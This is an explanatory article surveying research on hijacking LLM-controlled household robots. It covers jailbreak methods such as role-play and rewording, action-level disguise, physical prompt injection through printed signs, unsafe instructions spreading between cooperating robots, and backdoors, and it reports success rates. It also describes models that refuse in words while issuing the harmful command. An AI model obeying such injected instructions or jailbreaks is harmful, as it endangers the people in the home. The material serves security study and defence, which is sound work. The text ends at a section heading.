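# Remote hijacking of household robots controlled by language models

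## What it would mean to hijack a household robot run by a language model

A household robot senses its surroundings and moves by itself to do a job around the home, such as vacuuming a floor, mowing a lawn or carrying things. A robot controlled by a large language model (LLM) uses the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT to turn instructions and observations into plans or actions. Hijacking a robot means taking control of it against its owner's wishes. Remote hijacking is done from outside the home, usually over the internet.

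A household robot run by a language model combines two older security problems. Connected home devices, from baby monitors to door locks, have a long record of poor security, and language models have often followed instructions that they should have refused or ignored. These robots also have wheels, and a few have arms. Whether an outsider could take one over and hurt the people who live with it depends a good deal on how commands travel through the robot.

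### From a spoken request to a moving arm

Suppose someone says "bring me the cup". A microphone records the sentence, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. Perception software uses camera images of the room to identify a cup on a table two metres away. The text and a description of the scene then go to the language model. On many robots, the model runs on a remote server because larger models need more computing power than a battery-powered robot can carry.

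The model outputs a plan: go to the table, grasp the cup, go to the sofa, hand the cup over. Each step names a function, such as "go to" or "grasp", from the skill interface, the fixed set of functions that the model may call on the robot. The low-level controller is the software and electronics below this interface that turn a requested movement into motor currents. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also describes a feedback loop. After each action, the robot's sensors observe the outcome and the model corrects its plan, for example by having the robot try again if the cup has slipped.

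SayCan, a 2022 Google system that set the pattern for this planner design, chooses the next step by scoring every skill on the robot's list. The language model estimates how useful each skill would be for the request, and a second learned model estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current position. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two scores, neither of which measures whether the step would hurt anyone. For example, "grasp the cup" is useful from the start but has almost no chance of success from two metres away, so the robot drives first.

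A vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't use the list of skills. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples. Given the cup request, a VLA would produce a series of small arm and gripper movements, each based on the latest camera image, without first writing a plan.

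Each design has a security advantage over the other. In the planner design, every action is a readable request to the skill interface, so the maker can leave dangerous functions off the list and have software inspect each call. A VLA makes no such requests, so any check has to work on the movements themselves. But a VLA learns what it can do from the demonstrations in its training data and may be unable to carry out a harmful ten-step plan, whereas a planner built on a general chatbot can draw on everything the chatbot has learned. Some robots combine the two, with a language model that plans and a VLA that performs each step.

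Even a fully readable plan does not fully show whether a robot's actions will be dangerous. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty to physics, because a small change in posture, grip or material can turn a safe action into a hazardous one. For example, "Bring me the cup" becomes a dangerous request if the cup holds boiling water and the person on the sofa is two years old.

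### Where an outsider could gain command

The cup request involved the robot and perhaps one server. A consumer robot often has several more outside connections, and someone other than the owner might take command through any of them.

| Point in the chain | Ordinary job | What an outsider would gain there |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and camera | Supply speech and pictures | A chance to put words or images before the model |
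| Language model | Turns a request into a plan | Any skill on the interface, as far as the model complies |
| Phone app and account | Let the owner start, steer and watch the robot from anywhere | Whatever the owner can do, often including live video |
| Maker's cloud | Relays commands and video between app and robot | Possibly the same powers over many robots at once |
| Software updates | Replace the robot's programs | Lasting control of the robot's computer |
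| Teleoperation | Lets a person at a distance control the robot | Direct control of movement |
| The robot's own computer | Runs all of the above on the robot's side | Root access |

Root access is full administrative control of a robot's computer. Someone who has it can bypass the language model, send requests straight to the low-level controller and switch off checks that exist only in software, leaving only the limits built into the hardware.

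The cloud and the update system differ from the other points in how many robots an attacker can reach through them. All the robots of one maker that depend on the same servers, software or keys form a fleet, and a single flaw in what they share may expose every home in the fleet. An attack can spread just as widely without going through a server if the flaw is wormable, meaning that one compromised device can compromise others without human help.

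Two kinds of attack go through the language model itself, and people often confuse them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material the model reads, sees or hears, which the model follows as if its user had given it. An injected instruction to drive to the kitchen needs no jailbreak, because nothing in the request is forbidden; the problem is that it came from a stranger. Ma and colleagues attribute the weakness to the lack of strict isolation between a system's own rules and input from users or the surroundings.

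Unlike a jailbreak of a chatbot, a jailbreak of a robot must also get the model to produce commands that the robot can execute, a requirement that Huang and colleagues stress. Older jailbreaks often fail to do this because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that the robot does not have. This problem led to methods made for robots, such as RoboPAIR.

The same survey sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's internal weights. A grey-box attacker knows some of it, such as which language model the robot uses and how the planner calls its functions. A black-box attacker can only talk or type to the robot like any other user, and Huang and colleagues regard this as the most practical and common case. All three categories assume that the attacker can give the robot input, but a stranger in another country would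 first have to find a way to reach a robot in someone's home. Laboratory researchers already have that access, so a successful jailbreak in the laboratory shows much less about remote hijacking than it may seem to.

### Hijacking, malfunction and misuse

A robot that drops a pan on someone's foot because its software miscalculated where the counter ends has malfunctioned, but nobody took control of it. An owner who sends the robot to frighten a flatmate is misusing a machine they are entitled to control. A maker's employee who helps with the laundry by remote control and then lingers to look at the bedroom is abusing access that the owner granted for another purpose. A stranger who steals that employee's login and looks at the bedroom has hijacked the robot, because the owner never gave the stranger access.

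These cases differ in who gave the command and whether the owner had agreed to let that person control the robot. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better engineering reduces malfunctions. Session logs, staff supervision and a button that lets the owner end a session help against abusive operators. These measures do little against a stranger with a stolen login, whom the maker has to keep out.

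A former partner who has moved out but still has the app password is a less obvious hijacker. If they drive the robot around the old flat, they meet the definition above, because their permission ended with the relationship and they are controlling the robot against the owner's wishes. They exploit no software flaw. The owner gave them the password willingly, and the maker's servers see a valid login. This may well be the easiest kind of hijacking, since it takes no skill. Encryption and security patches don't help against it, but changing the password does, as does an app that shows who is logged in.

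The case is less clear if the partner who left also bought the robot and holds the account. The intruder is then the legal owner, and the person at risk may have no permissions in the app. The wishes of the people who live with the robot are a better test of whether it has been hijacked, but an account system built around a single buyer cannot record them.

### The robots in homes in late 2026

Nearly all household robots are cleaning robots. The market research firm IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) puts 2025 shipments at 32.72 million, a fifth more than the year before. Nearly three-quarters were vacuums. About 2 million were lawn mowers, an estimate based on IDC's figure of 1.32 million wire-free models, or 66.2% of the category. Growth continued in the second quarter of 2026, when makers shipped about 11.2 million cleaning robots, according to IDC data in 中金在线's *IDC：26Q2全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台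 同比增长21.5%* (2026). These included 7.9 million vacuums, 1.5 million pool cleaners and 0.9 million mowers. The number of robots in homes is larger than any year's shipments because machines from earlier years are still in use.

Companion toys, such as the robot Eiliko, are harder to count. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, records close to 20.1 million consumer robots sold in 2024, 97% of them for domestic tasks. The remaining 600,000 or so, which cover every other consumer use, give a rough ceiling for companion toys, although the count may leave out cheap talking toys. Sales of robots for care at home came to just 536.

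Humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, are rare by comparison. The IFR's later figures, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), show about 7,000 full-size humanoids (above 140 cm) sold worldwide in 2025, or one for every 4,700 cleaning robots in IDC's count. Sales have risen steeply since. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were about 19,100 according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), and more than 22,000 according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1* (2026). By the end of September, the year's total had passed 38,000, according to Counterpoint data in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

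Very few of these machines go to private homes. TechNode assigns more than 70% to industrial and commercial use, while Counterpoint Research puts more than 60% in entertainment and research, about 19% in service and guidance, 13% in manufacturing and 5% in logistics. The firms probably define their categories differently, since a humanoid hired for a shop opening fits both commerce and entertainment. Counterpoint's shares leave at most 3% for everything else. If all of those robots went to households, there would be fewer than 700 in six months, though a hobbyist's purchase might be counted as research. The third-quarter growth came mostly from parks, shops and other public venues.

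Few household products let a language model choose a robot's movements. IDC lists natural-language control among the uses of AI in cleaning robots, alongside obstacle avoidance and path planning, but names no product in which a language model chooses the movements. A vacuum that accepts a spoken "clean under the table" needs language software only to identify the place and start an ordinary cleaning routine. This is a minimal skill interface, and an attacker who controlled it could make the vacuum clean at the wrong time or in the wrong room. Talking companion toys use the model for conversation. An attacker who hijacked one could speak in a child's bedroom and perhaps see through a camera, but would have no robotic arm to control. IDC expects cleaning robots to connect gradually with door locks, cameras and speakers, which would give an intruder more functions to control even if the robot's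 body stayed the same.

The best-known attempt at a general household robot is Neo, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It stands 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, according to BOOM's *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (2026). Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, also reports a $499 monthly subscription and says the first robots are due to reach American homes in late 2026. Neo is meant to fold laundry and load dishwashers, and it has its own AI system, but a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over for tricky tasks. The operator can see whatever the robot sees inside the house, and 1X records the session to train the robot further.

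It is hard to tell from Neo's demonstrations how much the robot does alone. A July video showed its new hands screwing in light bulbs and picking grapes, but *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing an interview in *WIRED*, reports that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or steered them live. In February, 1X had announced a software update that it said would reduce human involvement. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described a robot on sale that works under an operator's control.

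Neo's normal service includes teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. An operator outside the home can see the rooms and move the robot's arms, and an intruder who gained the same access would not need to trick a language model. These sources include no reports of such an intrusion. Because of this design, the security of operator accounts and the owner's control over when a session begins matter as much as anything in the robot's AI.

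### Five premises

A threat model describes who might attack, what access they have, what they could do and what harm would follow. The claim that outsiders could use LLM-controlled robots to harm people at home depends on five premises, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **An attacker can make the language model act harmfully.** The evidence comes from experiments, which usually report an attack success rate: the share of attempts that produced the harmful result, as that experiment defined it.
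2. **An outsider can reach the robot.** Here the evidence is the record of flaws that security researchers have found in real products and in the servers behind them.
3. **The robot can do serious harm.** This depends on weight, speed and grip, on what lies within the robot's reach, and on who lives in the home.
4. **Someone would do it.** Motives count here, and so do the easier ways of hurting or robbing the same person.
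5. **Safeguards would not stop it.** The main ones are action-level safety filters, which check a proposed plan or movement and block or change it before the robot acts, and hardware interlocks, physical or separately wired limits that the robot's main software cannot override. Security updates and product law also belong here.

Some routes don't require the first premise. An intruder with root access or an operator's login doesn't need the language model, so those routes would stay open even if nobody could jailbreak it. The other four premises must all hold for the same robot in the same home, which is easy to forget when the evidence comes from a jailbreak in a laboratory, a security hole in a vacuum and the strength of a factory humanoid. Vacuums sell in the tens of millions but can barely push a chair, and hardly anyone has a Neo, which can carry 25 kg.

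## Jailbreaks: getting the robot's language model to accept harmful instructions

Companies that build language models train them to refuse harmful requests, and this training carries over to robots that run on those models. The first of the five premises is that an attacker can get past the refusals and make the robot do harm. Experiments since 2024 support this premise well for the models tested. They provide less evidence about the whole path from a spoken request to an injured person, because many of them measured only whether the model agreed or wrote a plan.

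### What a refusal leaves unprotected

Developers can train a chatbot to withhold bomb-making instructions because these are harmful in any setting. The danger of a robot's movement depends on its setting, so a model trained to refuse harmful text may fail to detect when a movement is dangerous.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog. After the dog refused a harmful request, the researchers asked for the same movements without the harmful details. It complied in 34 of 35 attempts, although the model's memory still contained the earlier exchange, including the purpose of the movements. The paper concludes that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". Stricter refusals would be hard to get right, because a robot that refused every later request to walk forward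 would be useless.

A model can also refuse a harmful request in words and still issue the command to carry it out. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that outputs a sentence for the loudspeaker and a list of functions for the robot to call. When the researchers asked a version running GPT-3.5 for a harmful act, it put an apology in the sentence and the harmful movement in the list. The control software acts on the list, so the robot would refuse aloud while making the movement.

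Zhang and colleagues score the language and the action in a response separately, as S_L and S_A, each 1 if safe and 0 if not. A response is safe only if S_L × S_A = 1. A polite refusal attached to a harmful movement scores 1 × 0 = 0, though a test of the reply alone would pass it. They attribute such mismatches to safety training that contains much more ordinary language than code, and to models' weaker grasp of what code will do. One of their trials is consistent with this explanation. On LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, software that compared the reply with the action cut the success rate of attacks that exploit the mismatch from 36% to 21%. It hardly affected attacks that reworded the request so that the model agreed to it in both language and action (60% before, 58% after).

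The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap using probabilities. Given an observation o and an attacker's input p, a model may be almost certain to reply safely (P(y_safe | o, p) ≈ 1), but the total probability of all unsafe actions, Σ P(a | o, p), can still exceed the threshold γ at which the robot acts. The survey applies this to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which generate words and movements from one vocabulary. The formula explains how a VLA could have this fault but doesn't show that one does, and the BadRobot experiments used planners that write text instead of VLAs.

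A jailbreak can get past a model's refusal without making the robot act. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 existing chatbot jailbreaks, of five kinds, on a robot planner. Harmful requests produced a harmful action 25% of the time without a jailbreak, but only 1% to 14% of the time with one. The rate fell because the jailbreaks pushed the model into a new role, in which it might agree to the request but no longer behaved as a robot's planner.

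*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) separates four stages at which an attack can succeed or fail: the model accepts the harmful intent, its plan changes, it produces commands that the robot can execute, and the physical consequence follows. The paper recommends reporting success at each stage. Few of the experiments do so, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

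### The experiments of 2024

Robey and colleagues designed RoboPAIR to obtain commands that a robot could execute. One language model proposes requests and revises them for up to ten rounds. A second scores how harmful the target's answers are, and a third scores whether the robot has the functions those answers call. For BadRobot, Zhang and colleagues used three fixed approaches: giving the model a villain's role, pressing it to supply an action regardless of what it said in reply, and rewording the harmful act as innocent-looking steps.

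| Target | Language model | Attacker's access | Tests | Plain requests that worked | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving planner, no car (RoboPAIR) | NVIDIA Dolphins | Everything, including the weights | 7 tasks, 5 tries each | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot (RoboPAIR) | GPT-4o | The model, its instructions and the system's design | 7 tasks, 5 tries each | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
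| Unitree Go2, a robot dog (RoboPAIR) | GPT-3.5, according to the robot | Spoken requests | 7 tasks, 5 tries each | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Robot planner, no robot (BadRobot) | GPT-4-turbo | Requests only | 277 requests | 25% | 65% to 83% |
| Two small robot arms (BadRobot) | GPT-4-turbo | Spoken requests | 35 per approach | 23% | 69% on average |

The three perfect scores measure different things. Dolphins only had to produce a text plan for dangerous driving. The Jackal had to carry out actions towards the goal, but its bomb task was only to find the most harmful place for a bomb. Robey and colleagues counted an attempt on the Go2 as a success only if the robot dog physically did what they had asked, though the acts were simple. To "deliver a bomb", for example, the dog had to walk forward a metre and sit down.

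Each perfect score also rests on only seven tasks, each tried five times. Attempts at the same task are not independent. Counting each task once, seven successes in seven tasks give a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 100%, compared with 90% to 100% if all 35 attempts were independent. The experiments therefore can't show that RoboPAIR always works, but they do show that it works far more often than asking plainly, which succeeded in 9 of 105 attempts across the three systems.

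Robey and colleagues class the Go2 test as black-box because they could only talk to the robot dog. But they had first got it to reveal the maker's hidden instructions to the model, which they used to prepare their requests on a computer. A casual visitor would know less, though perhaps this would not matter much, since a fixed template written by hand also succeeded in 31 of 35 attempts. The team also got the dog to switch off its obstacle avoidance, which made it walk into whatever was in its path. The language model could do this because Unitree had included the switch in the skill interface. A maker can remove such a function from the interface without having to make the model better at refusing harmful requests.

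In BadRobot's larger set of requests, GPT-4-turbo complied with 24% of plain requests for physical harm and 79% of those for sabotage. Giving it a villain's role raised its compliance with requests for physical harm to 92%. The three kinds of attack worked less well overall on GPT-4o, a newer model, with average success rates of 45% to 54%. On the real robot arms, attacks worked slightly less often than in the text-only tests, but about three times as often as plain requests.

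### From an accepted plan to a finished act

POEX, an attack that Lu and colleagues published in 2024, aims to produce harmful plans that a robot can execute. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues found plans that failed because of faulty logic, missing functions or movements the robot's joints could not make. POEX adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request, and a group of evaluating models checks whether the resulting plan could run. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, classes POEX as a white-box attack and notes that Lu and colleagues tested it on real robots. Robey and colleagues point out that such strings are awkward to use on a robot that only takes spoken commands, because they make no sense to read aloud.

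Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They applied each of five attacks to 300 unsafe household instructions, covering risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. The agent used GPT-4o in a simulated home, and an attack succeeded only if the home ended up in the harmful state. Without added protection, the attacks succeeded in 32% to 55% of cases, with an average of 48%. POEX reached 53%, even though its strings came from a smaller open model and not from GPT-4o.

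RoboPAIR reached 50% there, half its original score. The robots and tasks differed from those in the 2024 experiment. The newer result is probably a better guide to what an attacker could expect across a range of household tasks, because it draws on 300 instructions instead of seven tasks.

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) describes Blindfold, a system that changes the actions requested instead of using persuasive language to get a harmful request accepted. Blindfold uses a separate model under the attacker's control to turn a harmful goal into ordinary-looking movements, disguise the most revealing one and check that the robot could carry them out. Huang, Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can look at the room beforehand but gets only one attempt, which is more realistic than unlimited trial and error in front of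 a robot.

The tests of Blindfold used 187 harmful instructions in a simulated home, with a safeguard that checked both the request and the output. With GPT-4o as the robot's planner, 93.2% of Blindfold's attempts got past the safeguard and the robot completed 77.6% of those, or about 72% of all attempts. Plain requests got past the safeguard 27.4% of the time and the robot completed 26.4% of those, or about 7% of all attempts. With Phi-4, a smaller open model, 98.1% of Blindfold's attempts got past the safeguard, but the robot completed only about 46% of all attempts.

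These completion rates are approximate at best. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang, Yang and colleagues give a range of 60.3% to 74.5% across all eight models they tested, but 77.6% and 46.9% both fall outside it. They also had to drop instructions that the simulator could not support, which removes some of the cases in which a real attacker would fail because the robot could not do what was asked.

The same team then tried 20 instructions on a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. The instructions ranged from tearing a document to striking the user's head, with a toy in place of the user and water in place of a corrosive or toxic liquid. Eighteen got past the safeguards, and the arm completed 12 of those. The arm's limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles were on throughout. The completion rate was 60% of the 20 instructions, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval is about 36%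 to 81%.

Nobody was in danger during the experiment, but Huang, Yang and colleagues argue convincingly that it was still a fair test of the model's judgement, because the model's description of the scene mentioned a real person and a toxic liquid. They also gave the model the objects' coordinates so that camera errors would not decide the outcome. The experiment therefore skipped a step at which a real attack might fail, and they acknowledge that an attacker cannot normally see the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

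In these experiments, robots with stronger models also tended to complete more of the harmful tasks they had accepted. Better planning helps a robot carry out attacks as well as housework. Many of the failures to complete accepted tasks were therefore due to a lack of skill, which makers are working to improve.

### Models that produce movements directly

VLAs need separate evidence because they do not write a plan that anyone could read or refuse. Li and colleagues give the usual training objective, known as behaviour cloning:

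L(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l) ]

Here a_t is the movement that a human demonstrator made at time t, o_≤t is everything the robot had observed up to then, and l is the instruction. π_θ is the probability that the model, with settings θ, gives to that movement. Training lowers L by making the model more likely to copy the demonstration. The formula does not reward stopping or refusing. The language model inside a VLA may have learned earlier to refuse harmful text requests, but this stage of training does not teach it to connect a refusal with keeping the arm still. "Jailbreak" is therefore a slightly misleading word for an attack on a VLA trained only on such demonstrations, since the model may have no refusal behavior to bypass.

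A small change of wording can also do more damage in a VLA than in a chatbot, where a misread sentence leads to one bad answer. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how an altered instruction changes the robot's movement, which changes the scene that becomes the model's next input. The robot uses the same instruction throughout the task, so a slight bias can grow with each step.

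It therefore makes sense to judge attacks on VLAs by what the robot ends up doing. *JailWAM* (April 2026) does this in simulation for world action models, which are related to VLAs but also predict how the scene will change, and for two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5. Its success rate counts both motion failures and catastrophic risks. Only the latter are close to what people fear from a hijacked robot, so the combined rate would overstate the danger.

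There is less evidence for jailbreaks of vision-language-action models (VLAs) than the survey literature suggests. Li and colleagues list RoboPAIR and BadRobot among attacks on VLAs, but both were tested on systems that wrote text plans or called functions. Huang, Yang and colleagues expect systems built on VLAs to have weaknesses similar to those of the systems Blindfold attacked, because they still rely on a language model to understand instructions, but leave testing this to future work. Their guess is reasonable, although a VLA's limited repertoire of actions may offer some protection.

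### When one robot misleads others

If robots coordinate by sending each other messages in ordinary language, an attacker may need to persuade only one of them. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested this in simulations of a warehouse patrol, a hospital and a convoy carrying dangerous cargo. The attacker could talk to a single robot and knew nothing about its internal workings. Over several rounds, that robot passed the attacker's influence to its teammates through what looked like normal coordination.

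Of the 832 recorded unsafe events, the first robot triggered 38.5% directly and forwarded messages triggered the other 61.5%. In 44.2% of the events, the attacker's influence passed through at least three steps. In the fastest case, it reached the whole team after an average of three rounds.

The paper's most striking figure is an "obedience" of 1.00, which means that the first robot carried out every command it *accepted*. A robot that rejected 90 commands out of 100 and carried out the other ten would also score 1.00. "Infectiousness", which reached 0.90, is more informative. It is the average, across the other robots, of the share of each robot's possible violations that occurred, with more weight on influence that had passed through several robots.

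GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, got a perfect security score when the researchers tested a single robot with harmful requests adapted from BadRobot. In the warehouse team, it still had an infectiousness of 0.62, not far below the 0.69 of the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. This is probably because robots have to take their teammates' messages seriously to cooperate, and refusal training focuses on requests from users.

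Few homes have one robot that plans with a language model, let alone a team, so this route matters little for households today. The influence spreads only among robots that already work together and talk to each other, so unlike a wormable software flaw, it would not spread to the neighbours' house. The finding would become relevant at home if makers let a humanoid, a vacuum and a voice assistant give each other instructions in plain language.

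### Results on newer models

Many of the results above come from GPT-4o or older models. Huang, Liu and colleagues defend their use of GPT-3.5-Turbo by arguing that it matches what the Go2's voice system uses and that models of this class are fast enough for a robot that must react in real time. This is a fair defense for robots already sold, but it doesn't address the newer models a maker could install now.

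In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a model that Google built for robots. They gave it a still image with an instruction and allowed only two answers, "okay" or "deny". Across 590 images, it accepted about 12% of plainly harmful instructions. They then tried the 2024 attacks on 90 images made to cover 18 kinds of harm. RoboPAIR got the model to accept 81% of harmful goals, and BadRobot's rewording approach got it to accept 94%. With BadRobot's other two approaches, it accepted only 7% and 8%.

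Results on the other five sets of images ranged from 29% to 99% for rewording and from 17% to 78% for RoboPAIR. The villain's role reached 47% on one set. Developers may have made some progress against the cruder attacks, but an attack from 2024 could still defeat a robot model from 2026.

The one-word answers make two of these figures hard to interpret. The 8% for pressing a model to supply an action may be too low, because that attack exploits differences between what a model says and what it does, and a bare "deny" contains no action. The 94% for rewording may overstate the danger, because Yeke and colleagues counted agreement to the reworded instruction and no robot carried it out. In Wang and colleagues' simulated home, rewording led to harm least often of the five attacks, at 32%. The models and tasks were different, but softening a request until the model agrees may well remove some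 of the harm too.

Yeke and colleagues also gave plain requests, without jailbreaks, to GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5. These models rejected between 94% and 98% of the harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rejection rate for both harmful and harmless requests, rejecting about 5% of the harmless ones. High rejection rates for plain requests are a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks. The Gemini robotics model rejected 88% of plain harmful requests but accepted most of the reworded ones on four of the six image sets.

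### The attacker in the user's seat

The most serious objection is that nearly all of these experiments gave the attacker a user's access from the start. Robey and colleagues say that their attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 require physical access, which "significantly increases the barrier to entry". Zhang and colleagues say that misuse of their attacks would need access to the robot, carefully prepared requests, no basic safety monitoring and a suitable setting, such as one with a weapon within the robot's reach.

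Both teams still argue that publishing was right. They say that robots are becoming more independent and that makers need to know about weaknesses before the machines are common. They also expect attacks on robots to lead to better defences, as attacks on chatbots did. Both teams told the affected companies before publishing. These are good reasons for doing the research, but they do not answer the objection. The experiments are at least as relevant to misuse by an owner as to hijacking.

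Huang, Yang and colleagues set Blindfold in a mall, a factory or another public place where anyone may speak to the robot. In a private home, guests, workmen and children's friends can talk to the robot, but they are all in the room and the residents generally know who they are. The Go2 experiment comes closest to a remote attack, since the researchers sent their requests through Unitree's phone app. However, they were using a robot dog borrowed from a colleague's laboratory and did not have to break into anyone's account.

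A jailbreak is most useful to an attacker who can get words to the model but has no other control over the robot, or who wants the robot to do something that the manual controls in the owner's app do not offer. It adds little for an intruder who can already steer the robot through that app. The attack counts as remote only if the words come from outside the home.

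## Hidden instructions and planted triggers

An attacker can steer a robot's language model without speaking to the robot, either with a prompt injection, such as a note left in the camera's view, or with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model before it reaches the owner, so that a chosen word or object later triggers hidden behaviour. Researchers have made both work on real hardware. Among the best-known cases, only one worked entirely over the internet, and it controlled windows, lights and a boiler rather than a robot.

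### One stream of words and pictures

Many robots use a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. The owner's request and the camera image enter it separately, but the model converts both into the same kind of data before it produces an answer. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write this as:

y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

Here I is the camera image and p is the text that the robot's software passes to the model, including the owner's request. The functions f_v and f_t convert the image and the text, respectively, into lists of numbers in a shared format. The language model f_l takes both lists as input and produces the output y, such as a plan or a driving command.

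This formula doesn't distinguish the words in p, which are orders, from any words visible in I, which are part of the scene. A model may learn the difference in training, but it has no reliable way to tell who wrote what. Makers can't train a robot to ignore all writing, because a robot that fetches medicine has to read the label.

How often a model obeys a stranger's note depends on whether it pays attention to the note and whether it then does what the note says. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the two separately. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three baskets, placed one of 20 printed notes on it, and asked three models to plan a simple sorting task. An attack succeeded if the plan matched what the note's author wanted. The success rate is then roughly a product:

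P(success) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, if it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied with 76.7% of the notes it mentioned, so the attack succeeded 27% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned more notes (52.1%) but complied with fewer of them (56.4%), for a success rate of 29.4%. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had the lowest rates of both mentioning notes (24.2%) and complying with them (20.7%), and the attack succeeded only 5% of the time. A harmless greeting on the table never changed the plan.

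In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. The models treated it as a valid order and acted on it openly. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked best, succeeding in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the task.

A determined attacker would use the best of the 20 notes, not a random one, so the averages are a poor guide to what such an attacker could achieve. The best note succeeded 80% of the time, averaged over the three models. However, the worst result in this experiment was a plan to put fruit in the wrong basket, and no robot moved.

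*AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists several channels for hidden instructions besides written notes: typed text, transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's own stored memory and messages from other AI agents. A live takeover at the security contest GEEKCon used speech, although it exploited a software flaw.

### Signs and leaflets in front of the camera

Burbano and colleagues tested whether a printed sign could make a small robot car drive into an obstacle. They assumed an attacker who could put a sign in the camera's view but could not touch the car or break into its software. They also assumed the attacker knew the car's task and the standing instructions given to its model, which is more than most passers-by would know.

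The team parked a second car in the way, so that the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed 4% of the time. With a sign on the parked car, it did so 88% of the time, and with a sign beside the route, 92.5%. InternVL, a smaller open model, made the same error 17% of the time without a sign, 54% with a sign on the parked car, and 42% with one beside the route. These are probably rates of wrong commands rather than collisions, because the team scored photographs taken in different light and from different positions.

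In one trial, GPT-4o's explanation recognised that driving forward could cause a collision, but the model approved the move because the sign suggested it was safe. This is more worrying than the percentages because better hazard recognition would not have helped.

A sign's wording and appearance strongly affect whether the attack succeeds. Burbano and colleagues used software to search for effective versions of both. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimising their appearance as well raised this to about 73%. Signs with badly chosen words succeeded only 6% of the time, however they looked. An attacker would therefore need to prepare, and to have access to the same model or a similar one, but this isn't much of an obstacle when robots run on models that anyone can rent.

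The CHAI experiments involved cars and drones. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested a setting closer to a home, with malicious text on walls and furniture, though only in simulation. The attacker could not speak or type to the robot. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on Qwen3-VL and 59% on GPT-4o. A second version, meant only to stop the robot from doing its proper work, cut planning success by 77% on Qwen3-VL and 57% on GPT-4o. The researchers informed the companies behind the models and were still waiting for replies when they published.

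The best-known demonstration on a walking robot came from VicOne, a security firm that Trend Micro spun off in 2022. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) describes the demonstration, which VicOne's researchers gave at CYBERSEC 2026, a conference in Taiwan. They had trained a robot dog with a vision-language-action model (VLA) to respond to pictures. It took up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer, and drew a heart in the air with its front legs when it saw a smiling woman. A researcher then held a conference leaflet in front of the woman's picture. The leaflet had phrases about combat in large bold type among its ordinary text, and the dog threw a punch.

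The stage demonstration is weaker evidence than it appears. VicOne trained the model itself, so the demonstration doesn't show that any robot on sale would react in the same way, and there was no outside maker to issue a fix. iThome doesn't give the number of trials or mention a comparison with a leaflet that lacked the combat phrases. That comparison would have shown whether the words caused the punch or whether the half-hidden picture alone was enough. The greeting in Samarakoon and colleagues' experiment served as this kind of control. VicOne also sells protection against such attacks. Still, the result fits the more careful studies and adds a case in which injected text changed a physical movement without any written plan in between.

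### The calendar invitations

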